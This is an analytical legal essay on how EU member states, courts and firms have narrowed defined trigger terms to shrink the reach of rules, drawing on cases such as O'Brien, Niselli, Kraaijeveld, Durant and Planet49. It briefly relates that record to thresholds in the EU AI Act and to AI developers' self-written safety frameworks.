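# Narrowed definitions as a way around AI rules: the European record and what it predicts for frontier AI laws and company safety policies

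## Why a definition decides whether a rule applies

A statute imposes duties on a category it defines, such as "employer", "waste" or "general-purpose AI model", and a case outside the category is not covered, however strict the duties are. Definitional narrowing means giving such a term a smaller meaning than the rule's author gave it, so that the rule covers fewer cases. The European Union has a long record of it because member states write common EU rules into their own law and judges then compare the two texts. Laws on the most capable AI models also depend on defined terms, as do the safety policies that AI developers publish for themselves.

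Suppose a statute requires every "large operator" to file a yearly safety report, hire an outside auditor and tell the regulator about accidents. A large operator is any firm with more than 50 workers, and 100 firms qualify. The legislature then changes one line of the definition so that only workers on permanent contracts count. Forty firms that rely on agency staff no longer qualify, which leaves 60. The duties are worded exactly as before, so someone who compared only the duties in the old and new texts would miss the change. "Large operator" is a trigger term, meaning a defined term that decides whether a duty applies at all.

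The drop from 100 firms to 60 may understate or overstate how much protection is lost. The 40 excluded firms may account for a twentieth of all accidents if they are small and low-risk, or for half if agency work is concentrated in dangerous trades. The 60 may also fall further, since the new wording gives firms a reason to move staff off permanent contracts.

### Directives, regulations and the room they leave

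The EU legislates mainly through directives and regulations. Under Article 288 of EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, a regulation is binding in full and applies directly in every member state, so states don't have to write it into national law. A directive binds states to a result and leaves them the choice of form and methods. National authorities then write it into national law, a step called transposition, generally within two years, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *European Union directives*. The EU's working-time directive, for instance, sets rest periods and a limit on weekly hours, and each state drafts the law that applies them. Some directives set only minimum standards, which states may exceed.

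Each member state has to write a directive's trigger term into its own law, and can narrow the term when it does. A regulation removes that opportunity but leaves others. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has been the EU's data protection law since 2018. *The Role of Opening Clauses in Harmonization of EU Law* counts more than 69 opening clauses in it, which are provisions that let states add or adapt rules on a stated point. The campaign group EDRi warned that some of the GDPR's flexible provisions were broad enough for states to evade its normal requirements in large areas. A thesis on Stanford Law School's site, *General Data Protection Regulation*, concluded that states do legislate actively under the clauses, "sometimes even arguably beyond them".

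The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered the limits of a GDPR opening clause in a dispute about school lessons. In 2020 the German state of Hesse allowed schools to stream classes live to pupils at home. It required consent from the pupils or their parents but not from the teachers. The ministry relied instead on a state law that let employers process staff data where the employment relationship made this necessary. Hesse treated that law as one of the "more specific rules" for employee data that the opening clause permits. In *Hauptpersonalrat der Lehrerinnen und Lehrer* (2023), the CJEU held that a rule that only repeats the GDPR's general conditions does not qualify, because it must add suitable and specific safeguards for employees. States that use an opening clause must legislate so "as not to undermine the content and objectives" of the regulation.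 Hesse had not narrowed a definition, but this principle applies to definitions too.

Even a regulation without opening clauses would need people to apply it. The GDPR does not define "employee", so someone has to decide whether the term covers civil servants.

### Four routes to a smaller term

1. A national legislature writes a smaller term. When the UK transposed the EU directive on part-time work in 2000, it added a clause, Regulation 17, that left out judges paid by the day.
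2. A court or regulator reads the term narrowly, and the text stays as it was. When a retired part-time judge, Dermod O'Brien, claimed a pension under the directive, the UK government argued that judges hold an office and have no employment contract, so that the directive had never covered them and Regulation 17 was redundant. On that argument a reading alone would have done everything the written exclusion did.
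3. A regulated firm classifies itself outside the term. In the worked case the firm counts its own staff, and one that arrives at 49 files nothing. The same goes for AI developers, who are the first to know whether a training run has passed the 10^25 operations above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model carries systemic risk.
4. The rule's own author rewrites the term. The EU legislature can amend its regulations, and a company can revise its safety framework, the published policy in which it states which capabilities call for which safeguards.

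Some of these routes are easier to trace than others. Any lawyer can find an exclusion in a statute, and a court's narrow reading is usually on record. A firm's decision about itself may exist only in an internal memo or not be written down at all, which makes self-classification the hardest of the four to count. An author's rewrite is visible if somebody has kept the earlier version.

### Three tests

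Three questions distinguish the cases: does the term cover fewer firms, people or activities than before, did the rule permit the change, and did the change defeat the rule's purpose?

EU case law has used something close to these tests for decades. In *Amsterdam Bulb Bv v Produktschap Voor Siergewassen* (1977), an EU regulation set minimum export prices for some varieties of flower bulb, and a national measure set them for others. The EU's Court of Justice found no conflict, because the national measure created no exemptions from the common system, did not limit its scope and pursued the same aim.

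The CJEU stated the permission and purpose tests most clearly in the judge's pension case, *O'Brien v Ministry of Justice* (2012). The part-time work directive expressly let states define "employment contract" and "employment relationship", provided that their definitions respected its content. It also let a state exclude casual part-time workers for objective reasons after consulting employers and unions, and the state was meant to review the exclusion from time to time. The UK had not used this exception. The CJEU accepted that national law defined the terms, but held that a state cannot "remove at will" certain categories of people from the directive's protection. The UK could exclude judges only if their working relationship differed substantially from that of people whom national law treats as workers.

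A change can comply with the letter of a rule and still defeat its purpose. A state may also go beyond what a rule permits in some trivial way that harms nobody. I don't expect a test based on purpose to give clear answers, since most rules have several purposes and each party will pick the one that suits it. The part-time work agreement, for example, aimed both to remove discrimination and to take account of employers' needs.

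The purpose test rarely gives clear answers, because most rules have several purposes and each side will pick the one that suits it. For example, the part-time work agreement aimed both to remove discrimination and to take account of employers' needs. When a rule's author rewrites it, purpose is nearly all that remains to argue about, because an author with the power to amend a rule is allowed to change it by default.

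Four other things can be mistaken for definitional narrowing. The closest is permitted discretion. If the UK had used the directive's option to exclude casual workers, with reasons and consultation, fewer workers would have been covered, as the directive allowed. Another is honest clarification, which settles a doubtful case without changing the settled ones. In the Hesse case, the CJEU considered the ordinary meaning of "employee", then its context and the purposes of the rule, and concluded that the word includes teachers who are civil servants. That method is a fair guide to honest clarification. A clarification deserves more suspicion if it exempts every firm that lobbied for it.

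Late transposition means that a state has not yet written a directive into its law. This is easy to measure, and the EU does so through the "transposition deficit", the gap between the directives it has adopted and those that states have transposed, with a target of 1%, as EUR-Lex explains. A state that transposes on time but narrows a definition adds nothing to that gap. Weak enforcement doesn't change the definition. If the regulator in the worked case inspects ten firms out of 100, the other 90 still owe their reports, and a larger budget or pressure from a minister can improve enforcement within a year. The 40 firms outside the definition have no reporting duty for an inspector to enforce.

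### The legal correctives, step by step

Suppose the safety duties in the worked case come from an EU directive that sets the 50-worker limit, and the amended line is one state's version of that limit. A woman who lives next to one of the 40 released firms goes to court because the firm has stopped reporting accidents.

The judge has to establish what "worker" means. If the EU text does not refer to national law for a definition, the word is normally an autonomous concept, with one meaning across the Union whatever national law provides. The reasoning in the Hesse case was that legal labels such as "civil servant" vary "at the whim of national legislatures" and so cannot support a uniform rule. If the EU text does refer to national law, as the part-time work directive did, the state has more room to define the word, within the limits set in O'Brien's case.

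A national judge who is unsure what a term means in EU law can ask the CJEU through a preliminary reference. The CJEU interprets the law and the national judge then decides the case. The interpretation also binds other national courts that face a similar issue. Courts of last instance must refer, with three exceptions: the question is irrelevant, the CJEU has already answered it, or the answer leaves no reasonable doubt. The CJEU's *A national court or tribunal of last instance must always give reasons* (2026) reports a March 2026 ruling that these courts must explain specifically and concretely which exception applies, even where national law lets them dismiss appeals in summary form. This makes it harder for a supreme court to adopt a narrow reading without explaining why it did not refer the question. The process can still take years. O'Brien brought his claim in September 2005 and the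 CJEU ruled in March 2012, by which time Regulation 17 had been in force for more than eleven years.

Once the judge knows the EU meaning, they try to read the national statute to fit it. The Court of Justice's *Marleasing/Comercial Internacional de Alimentación* (1990) requires this "as far as possible", whether the national law is older or newer than the directive. How far the judge can go depends on the statute's wording. A judge can include agency workers if the statute counts "staff", but has little room to do so if it counts "staff on permanent contracts only".

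The next resort is direct effect, which means relying on the EU text itself in a national court. According to EUR-Lex, a directive has direct effect if the state has transposed it wrongly or not at all, and its terms are unconditional, sufficiently clear and precise, and give rights to individuals. Even then, individuals can rely on it only against the state. In the 1994 Faccini Dori ruling (available on BAILII), consumers could not use an untransposed directive to cancel contracts with traders.

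The CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-261/20 Thelen Technopark Berlin* (2022) shows how much this can cost. A property company, Thelen, had agreed a flat fee of €55,025 with an engineer, who later claimed a further €102,934.59 under Germany's statutory minimum rates. The CJEU had already held in 2019 that those rates breached an EU directive, but it ruled that EU law alone did not oblige the German court to set them aside in a dispute between private parties. Thelen could seek compensation from the German state.

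The woman in the worked case is in much the same position. Her opponent is a private firm, and a directive cannot by itself impose a duty on one. This is a serious gap here, because narrowed definitions usually release private firms from duties. She can sue the state, but she then has to show a loss, and she may not be able to prove that the missing accident report caused one.

She would be in a stronger position if the duties had come from a regulation. As the CJEU restated in the Hesse case, a regulation makes conflicting national law inapplicable merely by entering into force, and its own terms then govern private and public bodies alike. The Hessian provisions could still survive if the national court found that they met the GDPR's separate conditions for a legal basis in national law. A narrowed national definition is therefore easier to challenge when it conflicts with a regulation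 than when it is part of a law transposing a directive.

The remaining corrective does not depend on her at all. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can open an infringement procedure against the state. Its own account, the European Commission's *Infringement procedure*, sets out the sequence:

- a letter of formal notice, which the state usually has two months to answer;
- a reasoned opinion, a formal request to comply, again usually with two months;
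- referral to the CJEU, though most cases settle before this;
- if the state loses and still does not comply, a second referral, at which the Commission proposes a lump sum, a daily payment or both.

A state that never notifies its transposing law can face penalties the first time the Commission takes it to court, but one that notifies a law with a narrowed definition normally faces a longer procedure, which the Commission may be slow to start. Finland had until 5 July 2020 to transpose an amended waste directive. More than five years after that date, the European Commission (2026) announced a letter of formal notice to Finland, partly over the scope of "municipal waste" and the definition of "material recovery". A judgment against a state obliges it to change its law but, as Thelen discovered, does not by itself give one private party a defence against another.

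All of these correctives need a higher text and an outside body with authority to interpret it, and a company's safety framework has neither. The developer writes the terms, interprets them, applies them to its own models and may rewrite them. The Commission can bring infringement proceedings only against states. The developer's interpretation therefore stands unless a law provides otherwise, for instance by holding the developer to its published text or by giving an outside body the final say on what a capability threshold means.

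## Court rulings on narrowed definitions in employment and environmental law

The clearest rulings on narrowed definitions come from employment and environmental law. The EU has legislated in both fields largely through directives, so each member state has had to set out in its own statutes when the rules apply. The Commission or a claimant could then ask a court to compare the national wording with the EU wording.

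### "Undertaking" and "redundancy" in the UK

On 8 June 1994 the CJEU, then usually called the European Court of Justice, ruled against the UK in two cases with the same name.

Case C-382/92, *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1994), concerned a 1977 directive that protects employees when a business changes hands. Under the directive, their contracts pass to the new employer, the transfer itself is not a ground for dismissal, and both employers must inform and consult the employees' representatives. The directive covered the transfer of an "undertaking, business or part of a business". The UK regulations of 1981 covered "any trade or business" but excluded any undertaking "not in the nature of a commercial venture", so staff of non-profit bodies had no protection. The UK argued that the directive did not apply to such bodies because they carry on no economic activity.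 The CJEU rejected this argument because a body can carry on economic activity without seeking a profit.

The UK should have complied by 16 February 1979. According to Brightmine's *Transfer of undertakings 2*, a guide for employers, the exclusion lasted until 30 August 1993, fourteen and a half years after the deadline. Parliament passed the amending Act after the Commission sued in October 1992.

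The amendment came too late for workers whose jobs had already been transferred. In a case reported by the Law Gazette, a council handed its refuse collection to a private company, which took on the workers on worse terms. The claimant and 121 former colleagues sued the government for damages, arguing that the "commercial venture" wording had cost them their protection. Their claim was before the Court of Appeal in December 2003, ten years after the amendment removed the wording.

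One of the Commission's complaints in C-382/92 was that British tribunals applied the regulations only when ownership of the business changed hands, which was narrower than the directive. The complaint failed because the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, had told tribunals in March 1989 to read the regulations in line with the directive as far as possible, and the Commission could not cite a later decision that went the other way. A single national judgment corrected the narrow reading, but the written exclusion stayed until Parliament amended the text.

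The European Court of Justice's other judgment that day, C-383/92, dealt with a 1975 directive on collective redundancies. Employers planning them must consult the workers' representatives and notify a public authority, and the dismissals cannot take effect for at least 30 days after that notice. The directive defined collective redundancies as dismissals, above a certain number, for reasons "not related to the individual workers concerned". The British Act used the existing British term "redundancy", which courts took to mean that the business was closing or shrinking, or needed less work of a particular kind. An employer with steady business who dismissed people to reorganise the work therefore had no duty to consult. The UK conceded the point in its reply to the Commission's first formal letter. Parliament replaced the definition in 1993, about sixteen and a half years after the deadline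 for implementing the directive, 19 February 1977.

The UK had done well, though, by the usual measure of transposition, which is whether a state legislates on time. A 1991 Commission report, summarised in ITCILO's *Approximation of the laws of the Member States relating to collective redundancies*, listed the UK with Belgium, Denmark and the Netherlands as having met the deadline.

### Portugal's list of reasons

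Portuguese law narrowed the same term by counting dismissals as collective only when the employer had structural, technological or cyclical reasons, according to a case summary by the Ministry of Justice of Georgia. Workers dismissed for other reasons unrelated to them individually, such as a fire at the plant, fell outside the definition. The CJEU ruled against Portugal in *Commission v Portugal* (C-55/02) on 12 October 2004, nearly nineteen years after the country joined the Community and took on its employment directives.

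It is unclear when, or whether, Portugal corrected this. Eurofound's *Definition of collective dismissal* (2015), a database entry from the EU's agency for working conditions, shows that the 2009 Labour Code still required the employer to prove market, structural or similar grounds. Other articles of the code may cover the remaining cases, so this article alone does not show whether Portugal now complies.

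### "Discard" in Italian waste law

EU waste law covers any substance in its listed categories "which the holder discards or intends or is required to discard". Italy's waste decree of 1997 copied that definition. In July 2002 the government issued an emergency decree on taxation, privatisation and spending on medicines, and Article 14 narrowed the definition through an "authentic interpretation" of the word "discard" (CMS Law-Now, *The definition of waste under Italian law*, 2003). The definition in the 1997 decree still matched the EU's word for word.

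Under Article 14, holders discarded a material only if they put it through a disposal or recovery operation on an official list, or intended or had a duty to do so. Leftovers from production or consumption were exempt from the waste rules if somebody reused them, either untreated and without harm to the environment or after treatment that did not count as a listed recovery operation. Firms could now store and move these materials without waste permits, to the detriment of people living nearby.

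In *Criminal proceedings against Antonio Niselli* (2004), a criminal court in Terni hearing a case about scrap metal asked the CJEU whether a narrower definition of waste was lawful. The CJEU held that states cannot limit the definition to materials that go through listed operations, or exclude all reusable residues from it.

The CJEU explained the flaws more fully in *Commission of the European Communities v Italian Republic* (2007), an infringement case about the same article. The Italian test was circular, because an operation counts as waste disposal or recovery only if the material is already waste. Read literally, the test would also have turned some useful products into waste. It also failed to cover abandoned material, because the holder had not put it through a listed operation. The court accepts a narrow exception for by-products, where reuse is certain, needs no prior processing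 and forms part of the production process. Italy said that it had only spelled out this case law, but its text exempted a residue merely because someone could reuse it.

The dispute continued in Italian courts after the Niselli ruling. EUFJE (2005), a table of national cases prepared for a conference of environmental judges, records a decision by Italy's Court of Cassation that judges must apply the Italian rules even where they conflict with EU directives, because the directives do not apply directly in Italy. The case note *Euro Tombesi* describes earlier Italian decree-laws that separated reusable "residues" from "waste" and gave the residues simplified procedures.

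### Size thresholds in the Netherlands and Ireland

A number can also be a trigger term. A 1985 directive requires projects likely to affect the environment significantly "by virtue inter alia of their nature, size or location" to undergo an environmental impact assessment, a study of their likely effects, before the authorities approve them. For many classes of project, states may set criteria or thresholds to decide which ones need a study.

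The Netherlands required an environmental impact assessment for a dyke only if it was at least 5 km long with a cross-section of at least 250 square metres. Kraaijeveld, a waterway firm, challenged a dyke scheme at Sliedrecht that would have cut it off from navigable water and, it feared, ruined it. The scheme had not been assessed because it fell below the thresholds. Kraaijeveld and the Commission told the CJEU that no river dyke project in the country reached them. The Dutch government replied that the exempted projects did no harm. It also argued that dykes were not "canalization and flood-relief works", partly because a European directive could hardly be meant for something built mainly in one country.

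In *Aannemersbedrijf P.K. Kraaijeveld BV e.a. v Gedeputeerde Staten van Zuid-Holland* (1996), the CJEU rejected the argument about dykes. It also rejected the Commission's view that authorities must check every project individually, whatever its size, since that would make thresholds pointless. But it held that a state cannot set thresholds so high that in practice every dyke project is exempt in advance, unless all the exempted projects, taken together, are unlikely to have significant effects. A national court that can raise such points itself must check this even if no party mentions it.

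The Dutch government had by then dropped the size criteria, in a decree of 4 July 1994, six years after the directive's deadline. It lost another case under the same directive in 2009, *Commission v Netherlands*, again over thresholds based on project size.

Ireland required an environmental assessment only for projects that reached a size threshold, regardless of their location. The thresholds were 50 hectares for peat extraction, 100 for land reclamation and 70 for new forests (200 until 1996). In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the Commission described Clonfinane Bog, which the state had proposed as a natural heritage area. Extraction began there in 1994 on less than 50 hectares and had passed that threshold by 1996, when someone first asked about an assessment. In the Burren, a limestone region full of archaeological remains, a survey found 59 newly reclaimed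 sites totalling 256 hectares, none of which had been assessed. Ireland did not dispute that no peat project had ever undergone an assessment.

Ireland argued that the 50-hectare threshold separated commercial extraction from traditional turf cutting, and that the Commission had not shown that anyone had abused the thresholds. In April 1997, a minister had told the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, that Ireland's thresholds were stricter than those of member states generally.

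The CJEU held that thresholds based on size alone exceeded Ireland's discretion, since even a small project can do serious damage in a sensitive place. Ireland had also failed in its duty to stop developers from splitting a large project into several small ones. The court rejected one complaint because the Commission had not shown that sheep farming, which had degraded large areas in the west, was a "project".

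In May 2001 a minister told the Oireachtas that the government was still negotiating with the Commission over how to comply. The *European Communities (Environmental Impact Assessment) (Amendment) Regulations, 2001* (Land Portal, 2001) followed later that year, about thirteen years after the July 1988 deadline. They lowered the mandatory thresholds to 50 hectares for forests and 30 for peat, according to the text on vLex.

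The European Commission's *June infringements package* (2026) announced that Ireland would go back to the CJEU because authorities had not enforced the amended law and significant peat cutting continued without planning permission or assessment, especially on sites below 50 hectares. The Irish Times' *EU is taking Ireland to court* (2026) dates the first comprehensive rules on peat extraction to 2019.

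### Terms with an EU meaning and terms left to national law

The redundancy and waste cases involved autonomous concepts of EU law. Legal Guide's *Collective Redundancies* traces the rule for such concepts to the Portuguese case, among others. Here the judge only has to compare the national definition with the EU one, and a state that has left something out has little to argue.

Some directives refer to national law, and states have read this as permission to decide who is covered. The UK did so in both British cases of 1994. The two directives defined workers' representatives as those "provided for by the laws or practices of the Member States", or in almost the same words. In Britain, union representation depended on the employer agreeing to recognise a union, so the UK concluded that where an employer refused, there were no representatives and no duty to consult. The CJEU rejected this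 reading because it would have let the state decide whether the duty applied at all. National law could determine only how representatives were chosen, and the state had to make sure that workers could have some.

In the case of Dermod O'Brien, the retired part-time judge, the reference to national law was much wider because it covered the employment relationship itself. The UK Supreme Court had asked how to judge a national exclusion, and suggested considering the number of people affected, the special position of judges and how deliberate the exclusion was. The European Court of Justice instead allowed the exclusion only if judges' working relationship differed substantially from that of workers, and added that calling judges "office holders" was not enough to decide this.

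The case then returned to the UK Supreme Court, which decided on 6 February 2013 (Law Gazette, *'Worker'*) that part-time judges paid by the day were workers with a right to a pension on equivalent terms (summary of *Ministry of Justice (formerly Department of Constitutional Affairs) v O'Brien*, 2013). A further dispute went back to the CJEU over whether O'Brien's years of service before 7 April 2000, the UK's deadline for implementing the directive, counted towards the pension. In November 2018 the CJEU ruled that they did (ICLR, *Ministry of Justice v O'Brien (No 2)*, 2018).

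When an EU law leaves a definition to national law, a state still cannot exclude whomever it likes, but its exclusions are harder to challenge. The UK conceded the redundancy point in its first letter to the Commission because its definition plainly did not match the EU's. It fought for more than seven years over judges, where it could claim that the definition was a matter for national law.

### A narrow reading that the CJEU upheld

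An autonomous concept can also have a narrow meaning. British law required consultation when an employer proposed to dismiss 20 or more people "at one establishment" within 90 days. After the British retail chain Woolworths collapsed in November 2008, tribunals compensated staff of its larger shops for the lack of consultation. But they treated each shop as a separate establishment, so workers in shops with fewer than 20 staff got nothing. WageIndicator's *Minimalistic ECJ ruling on important redundancy case* (2015) puts their number at 3,200 at Woolworths and 1,200 at Ethel Austin, another failed retailer.

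In July 2013 an appeal tribunal sided with the workers. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it decided to ignore the words "at one establishment" and count dismissals across the whole business. The Court of Appeal then asked the CJEU what the directive meant. Eurofound reports that the UK government and the Commission both argued for the narrower meaning, although the Commission normally challenges narrow definitions.

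The CJEU agreed with them on 30 April 2015. According to the press release *The Court clarifies the term 'establishment' in connection with collective redundancies* (2015), an establishment is the unit where the dismissed workers were assigned to do their jobs. States cannot give the term a different meaning, and the directive did not oblige the UK to add up dismissals across shops. The UK had therefore not narrowed the directive's definition, although some 4,400 people went without compensation. The definition came from older case law. In Rockfon, a 1995 Danish case, it had helped workers, because it stopped a group of companies from avoiding consultation by placing decisions about dismissals in a separate office.

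British judges still read some of the other trigger terms in the redundancy rules narrowly. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes an appeal ruling on when an employer is "proposing" to dismiss 20 or more people. Under the ruling, an employer who proposes ten dismissals, and another ten two months later, has not necessarily proposed 20 at any point. This leaves employers some room for the kind of splitting that the CJEU had told Ireland to prevent, and since Brexit British courts can no longer ask the CJEU whether the reading is right.

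### How long correction took

The table gives the time from the transposition deadline to the date the state changed its law or its top court overrode that law. For Portugal and Italy, the end date is the CJEU's ruling, because the date of correction is unclear or disputable. For Italy, the start date is the 2002 decree, because the earlier Italian text had copied the directive. The table omits the Woolworths case because there was nothing to correct.

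| State and term | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, "discard" | July 2002 (decree) | December 2007 (ruling) | 5.4 |
| Netherlands, size of dykes | July 1988 | July 1994 | 6.0 |
| UK, part-time judges | April 2000 | February 2013 | 12.8 |
| Ireland, size of peat and forestry projects | July 1988 | 2001 | about 13 |
| UK, "undertaking" | February 1979 | August 1993 | 14.5 |
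| UK, "redundancy" | February 1977 | August 1993 | 16.5 |
| Portugal, "collective redundancies" | January 1986 (accession) | October 2004 (ruling) | 18.8 |

The median is about 13 years. The two doubtful rows, Italy and Portugal, are at opposite ends of the list, so an error of several years in either would not change the median. If Ireland's period ended with the 2019 rules, the median would be 14.5 years.

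Slow starts explain part of the delay. The Commission sued over the British definition of "undertaking" more than thirteen years after the deadline. But it sent Ireland a first formal letter in October 1989, fifteen months after the deadline there, and the case still took ten years to reach judgment. The Commission sent a second letter in 1991 and a reasoned opinion in 1993, then went to court in December 1996. Against Italy it moved within about three months of the decree. Because Italy answered the first letter late, the Commission treated its own reasoned opinion as void and issued another. It then issued a further one to take account of the Niselli case, and sued in June 2005. Although the Commission acted promptly and there was an earlier ruling on the same wording, more than five years passed between the decree and the judgment.

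A lawsuit can still lead a government to change a definition before the court rules. The UK and the Netherlands changed their definitions before the CJEU ruled on them. But the Dutch change came before the case was referred to the CJEU, so the Sliedrecht lawsuit may have had little to do with it.

### What the case reports leave out

Seven rulings are weak evidence of how often states narrow definitions, because the cases that reach judgment are a selected group. A case gets that far only if somebody notices the narrower definition, complains and persists for years, and the state refuses to settle. The Commission's package of June 2026 suggests how few do. It contained 34 formal notices, 12 reasoned opinions and six referrals to court, by the count in The Brussels Times' *Member states face EU court as emissions and wildlife protections falter*, while the Commission closed 59 cases because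 the states had solved the problem. The package also included a narrowed trigger term. An EU directive gives suspects and accused persons a right to legal aid, and the Commission objected that Bulgaria and Poland grant it only to people formally charged. If the two governments amend their laws now, these cases will end without a judgment.

The table may overstate or understate the usual delay because of how its cases were selected. It omits states that correct their laws after the Commission's first letter, which makes correction look slower than it usually is. It also omits narrowings that nobody has noticed, and leaving out these uncorrected cases makes correction look faster. Studies that sample transposing laws at random are a better guide to how common narrowed definitions are.

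The reports also contain little information about harm. In the Irish case, the CJEU held that the Commission need not prove any actual effects, because the defect lies in "the wording of the legislation itself". This makes infringements easier to establish, but it also means nobody has to count the workers or hectares affected. The figures for Woolworths exist because unions were claiming money for named people.

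Motive is even harder to establish, because the CJEU can find a breach without it. The British definition of redundancy looks like habit, since Parliament already had a word for losing one's job and used it. As for "undertaking", a minister told Parliament in December 1992 that the British regulations could apply to transfers from the public to the private sector and that this had "always been the case" (Hansard, 1992). He may have believed it, though the Commission had sued two months earlier and the government was contracting out public services at the time. Ireland had a real concern about sparing farmers the cost of a study before they cut turf, but acting on it also exempted an industry. Italy told the CJEU that it preferred to rely on the producers of waste because some of the contractors they might otherwise give it to operated "on the fringes of the law".

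The UK Supreme Court came closest of any court to finding intent when it remarked in O'Brien's case that the clause on part-time judges had "some appearance of being a deliberate ad hoc exclusion". The CJEU decided the case without addressing the remark.

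## Court rulings and reforms on narrowed definitions in data protection

A 1995 directive governed data protection in the EU until May 2018, when a regulation, the GDPR, replaced it. The GDPR kept almost the same definition of "personal data", the main term that determines whether the law applies. It means "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". People can ask a company or public body for a copy of such information about them, have mistakes corrected and complain to a regulator about how it is used, but they have none of these rights over information outside the definition.

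### "Personal data" in Britain and Ireland

Michael Durant lost a lawsuit against Barclays Bank and complained about the bank to the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator. In 2001 he asked the FSA for everything it held about him. The FSA sent copies of some computer records, with other people's names removed, and refused to hand over its paper files. Durant sued under the Data Protection Act 1998, which implemented the EU directive in the UK and kept close to its definition of personal data.

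In *Durant v Financial Services Authority* (2003), the Court of Appeal rejected Durant's claim, holding that a record was not his personal data just because a search for his name had found it. The judges asked whether the information was biographical in a significant sense, meaning it went beyond noting his part in some event, and whether he was its focus. They concluded that the FSA's records were not about him because they dealt with Barclays and with the FSA's own handling of a complaint.

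The Act covered paper records only if they formed a "relevant filing system". The judges read this term narrowly too, requiring a system roughly as easy to search as a computer database. One FSA file held Durant's complaint papers in date order behind a divider marked with his name, but it did not qualify because a reader would have had to leaf through the papers to learn what they said about him.

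Parliament had not changed the wording of the law. The judges believed they were serving the directive's purpose, which they took to be protecting privacy, whereas Durant wanted documents for his dispute with a bank.

The Commission sent the UK a letter of formal notice in 2004. According to press reports in 2007, its complaints covered eleven of the directive's 34 articles, including the one with the definitions. The Commission issued a reasoned opinion in June 2010, but the points it published then concerned the British regulator's weak powers and limits on compensation. The case never reached the CJEU.

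British institutions had meanwhile moved back toward the EU definition of personal data. In 2007, after the EU's data protection authorities had published a broader joint reading of the term, the regulator replaced its guidance on Durant and kept the biographical test only for doubtful cases. The Court of Appeal similarly held in 2014 that a name is normally personal data. The ruling benefited three junior FSA officials, whose names a man had requested under freedom of information law. That law exempts most personal data, so a broad definition can also keep information from the public.

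The CJEU interpreted the term "personal data" in an Irish case. Peter Nowak, a student accountant, failed an exam several times and in 2009 asked to see his scripts. The accountants' institute refused, and the Data Protection Commissioner told him that exam scripts "would not generally constitute personal data", according to The Irish Times' *Failed exam candidate gets right to written paper in ECJ ruling*. He lost in the lower courts before Ireland's Supreme Court asked the CJEU for a preliminary ruling.

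The Court of Justice of the EU (2017) ruled for Nowak, holding that his exam answers were personal data. It reasoned that the words "any information" show that the legislature wanted a wide scope. Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them, and it need not be private or sensitive. According to the court's press release, it made no difference whether the examiner could tell whose script he was marking. Little of the Durant test could survive this reasoning, because an answer about management accounting is hardly biographical. The examiner's comments were also personal data, but the court added that a candidate cannot use the right to correct personal data to improve his answers.

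The CJEU had earlier read "personal data" more narrowly. In 2014 it held that the facts about an applicant in a Dutch immigration file were his personal data, but the legal analysis in the same file was not. In 2018 it took a broad view of which paper records count as a filing system, in a case about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland made while preaching door to door. It held that the notes formed a filing system if the preachers had organised them so that they could easily find a person again, even without index cards or lists.

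The ruling in Nowak came fourteen years after the one in Durant. Nowak's case took more than eight years, and by the time he won, the exam he wanted to challenge was long past.

### Spain's stricter rule

The 1995 data protection directive set a minimum and a maximum level of protection, because it was meant both to protect people and to let data move freely between member states. A state could therefore lose in court for requiring more than the directive did, as well as for requiring less.

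Under the directive, a company could use personal data without consent if it had a legitimate interest that the person's own interests did not outweigh. A Spanish decree of December 2007 also required the data to appear in public sources, such as telephone directories. Two trade associations, ASNEF for lenders and FECEMD for direct marketers, asked the Spanish Supreme Court to annul the requirement.

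In *ASNEF and FECEMD* (2011), the CJEU held that the directive's list of lawful grounds was exhaustive and that states could not add conditions to it. A national court could still give weight to whether the data were already public, since using unpublished data intrudes more on the person, but the state could not decide the outcome in advance for a whole category of data. The CJEU also held that the provision had direct effect, and the Spanish Supreme Court annulled the condition in February 2012, about four years after the decree took effect.

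This was quick compared with the employment and environmental cases, partly because of who the parties were. The claimants were trade associations with money and lawyers, and they were challenging the state, against which a directive can have direct effect. Their victory left Spaniards with less protection than the decree had given them, because the CJEU was defending the common meaning of the rule, which in this case was weaker than Spain's.

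### IP addresses and cookies in Germany

Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party politician, objected to federal government websites recording visitors' IP addresses. The addresses were dynamic, meaning they changed between connections, and only the internet provider knew which customer had used which address. German lawyers disagreed about whether such addresses were personal data. The "absolute" view was that they were, because somebody could identify the visitor, while the "relative" view was that it depended on whether the website operator could.

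The Court of Justice of the EU took a middle position in its *Judgment in Case C-582/14* (2016), ruling that a dynamic IP address is personal data for a website operator if the operator has legal means of identifying the visitor with the access provider's help. German law appeared to give operators such means, since they could ask the authorities to obtain the visitor's name after a cyberattack. The court excluded cases where the law prohibits identification, or where identification would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of it is insignificant.

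Breyer's other argument was less successful. Under the usual reading of the German Telemedia Act, website operators could use visitors' data without consent only to provide and bill for the service. The CJEU held, as it had for Spain, that national law cannot rule out other legitimate interests in advance, and that operators may have a legitimate interest in defending their sites. Mondaq's *German Federal Supreme Court confirms dynamic IP addresses may constitute personal data* reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the ruling in May 2017 and read the German statutes in line with the directive. The Federal Court left a lower court to weigh the government's interest in security against Breyer's privacy.

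The German dispute about cookies was about what counts as "consent". The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires the user's consent before a website stores or reads information on their device, unless this is necessary for the service. The EU added that requirement in 2009 and gave states until May 2011 to put it into national law. Germany maintained that its existing law was enough and kept its Telemedia Act, which let companies build advertising profiles under a pseudonym unless the user objected, in effect treating silence as consent.

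A state can also narrow a duty by broadening an exception to it. Consent, for example, lifts the ban on tracking. Germany had not redefined consent, but its rule on objections had the same effect as a broader definition would have had.

The test case involved an online lottery that Planet49 ran in 2013. The entry page had a pre-ticked box that allowed an advertising service to set cookies. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations sued. In *Planet49* (2019), the CJEU held that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked is not consent, whether or not the cookies hold personal data. It also held that sites must tell users how long the cookies last and whether third parties can read them.

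The Federal Court of Justice then had to reconcile this with a statute that allowed profiles unless the user objected. In May 2020 it ruled that a lack of valid consent could count as the objection. This is about as far as a court can go under the *Marleasing* duty to interpret national law in line with a directive. Parliament replaced the provision with one that follows the EU wording, which took effect on 1 December 2021, ten and a half years after the deadline for implementing the directive.

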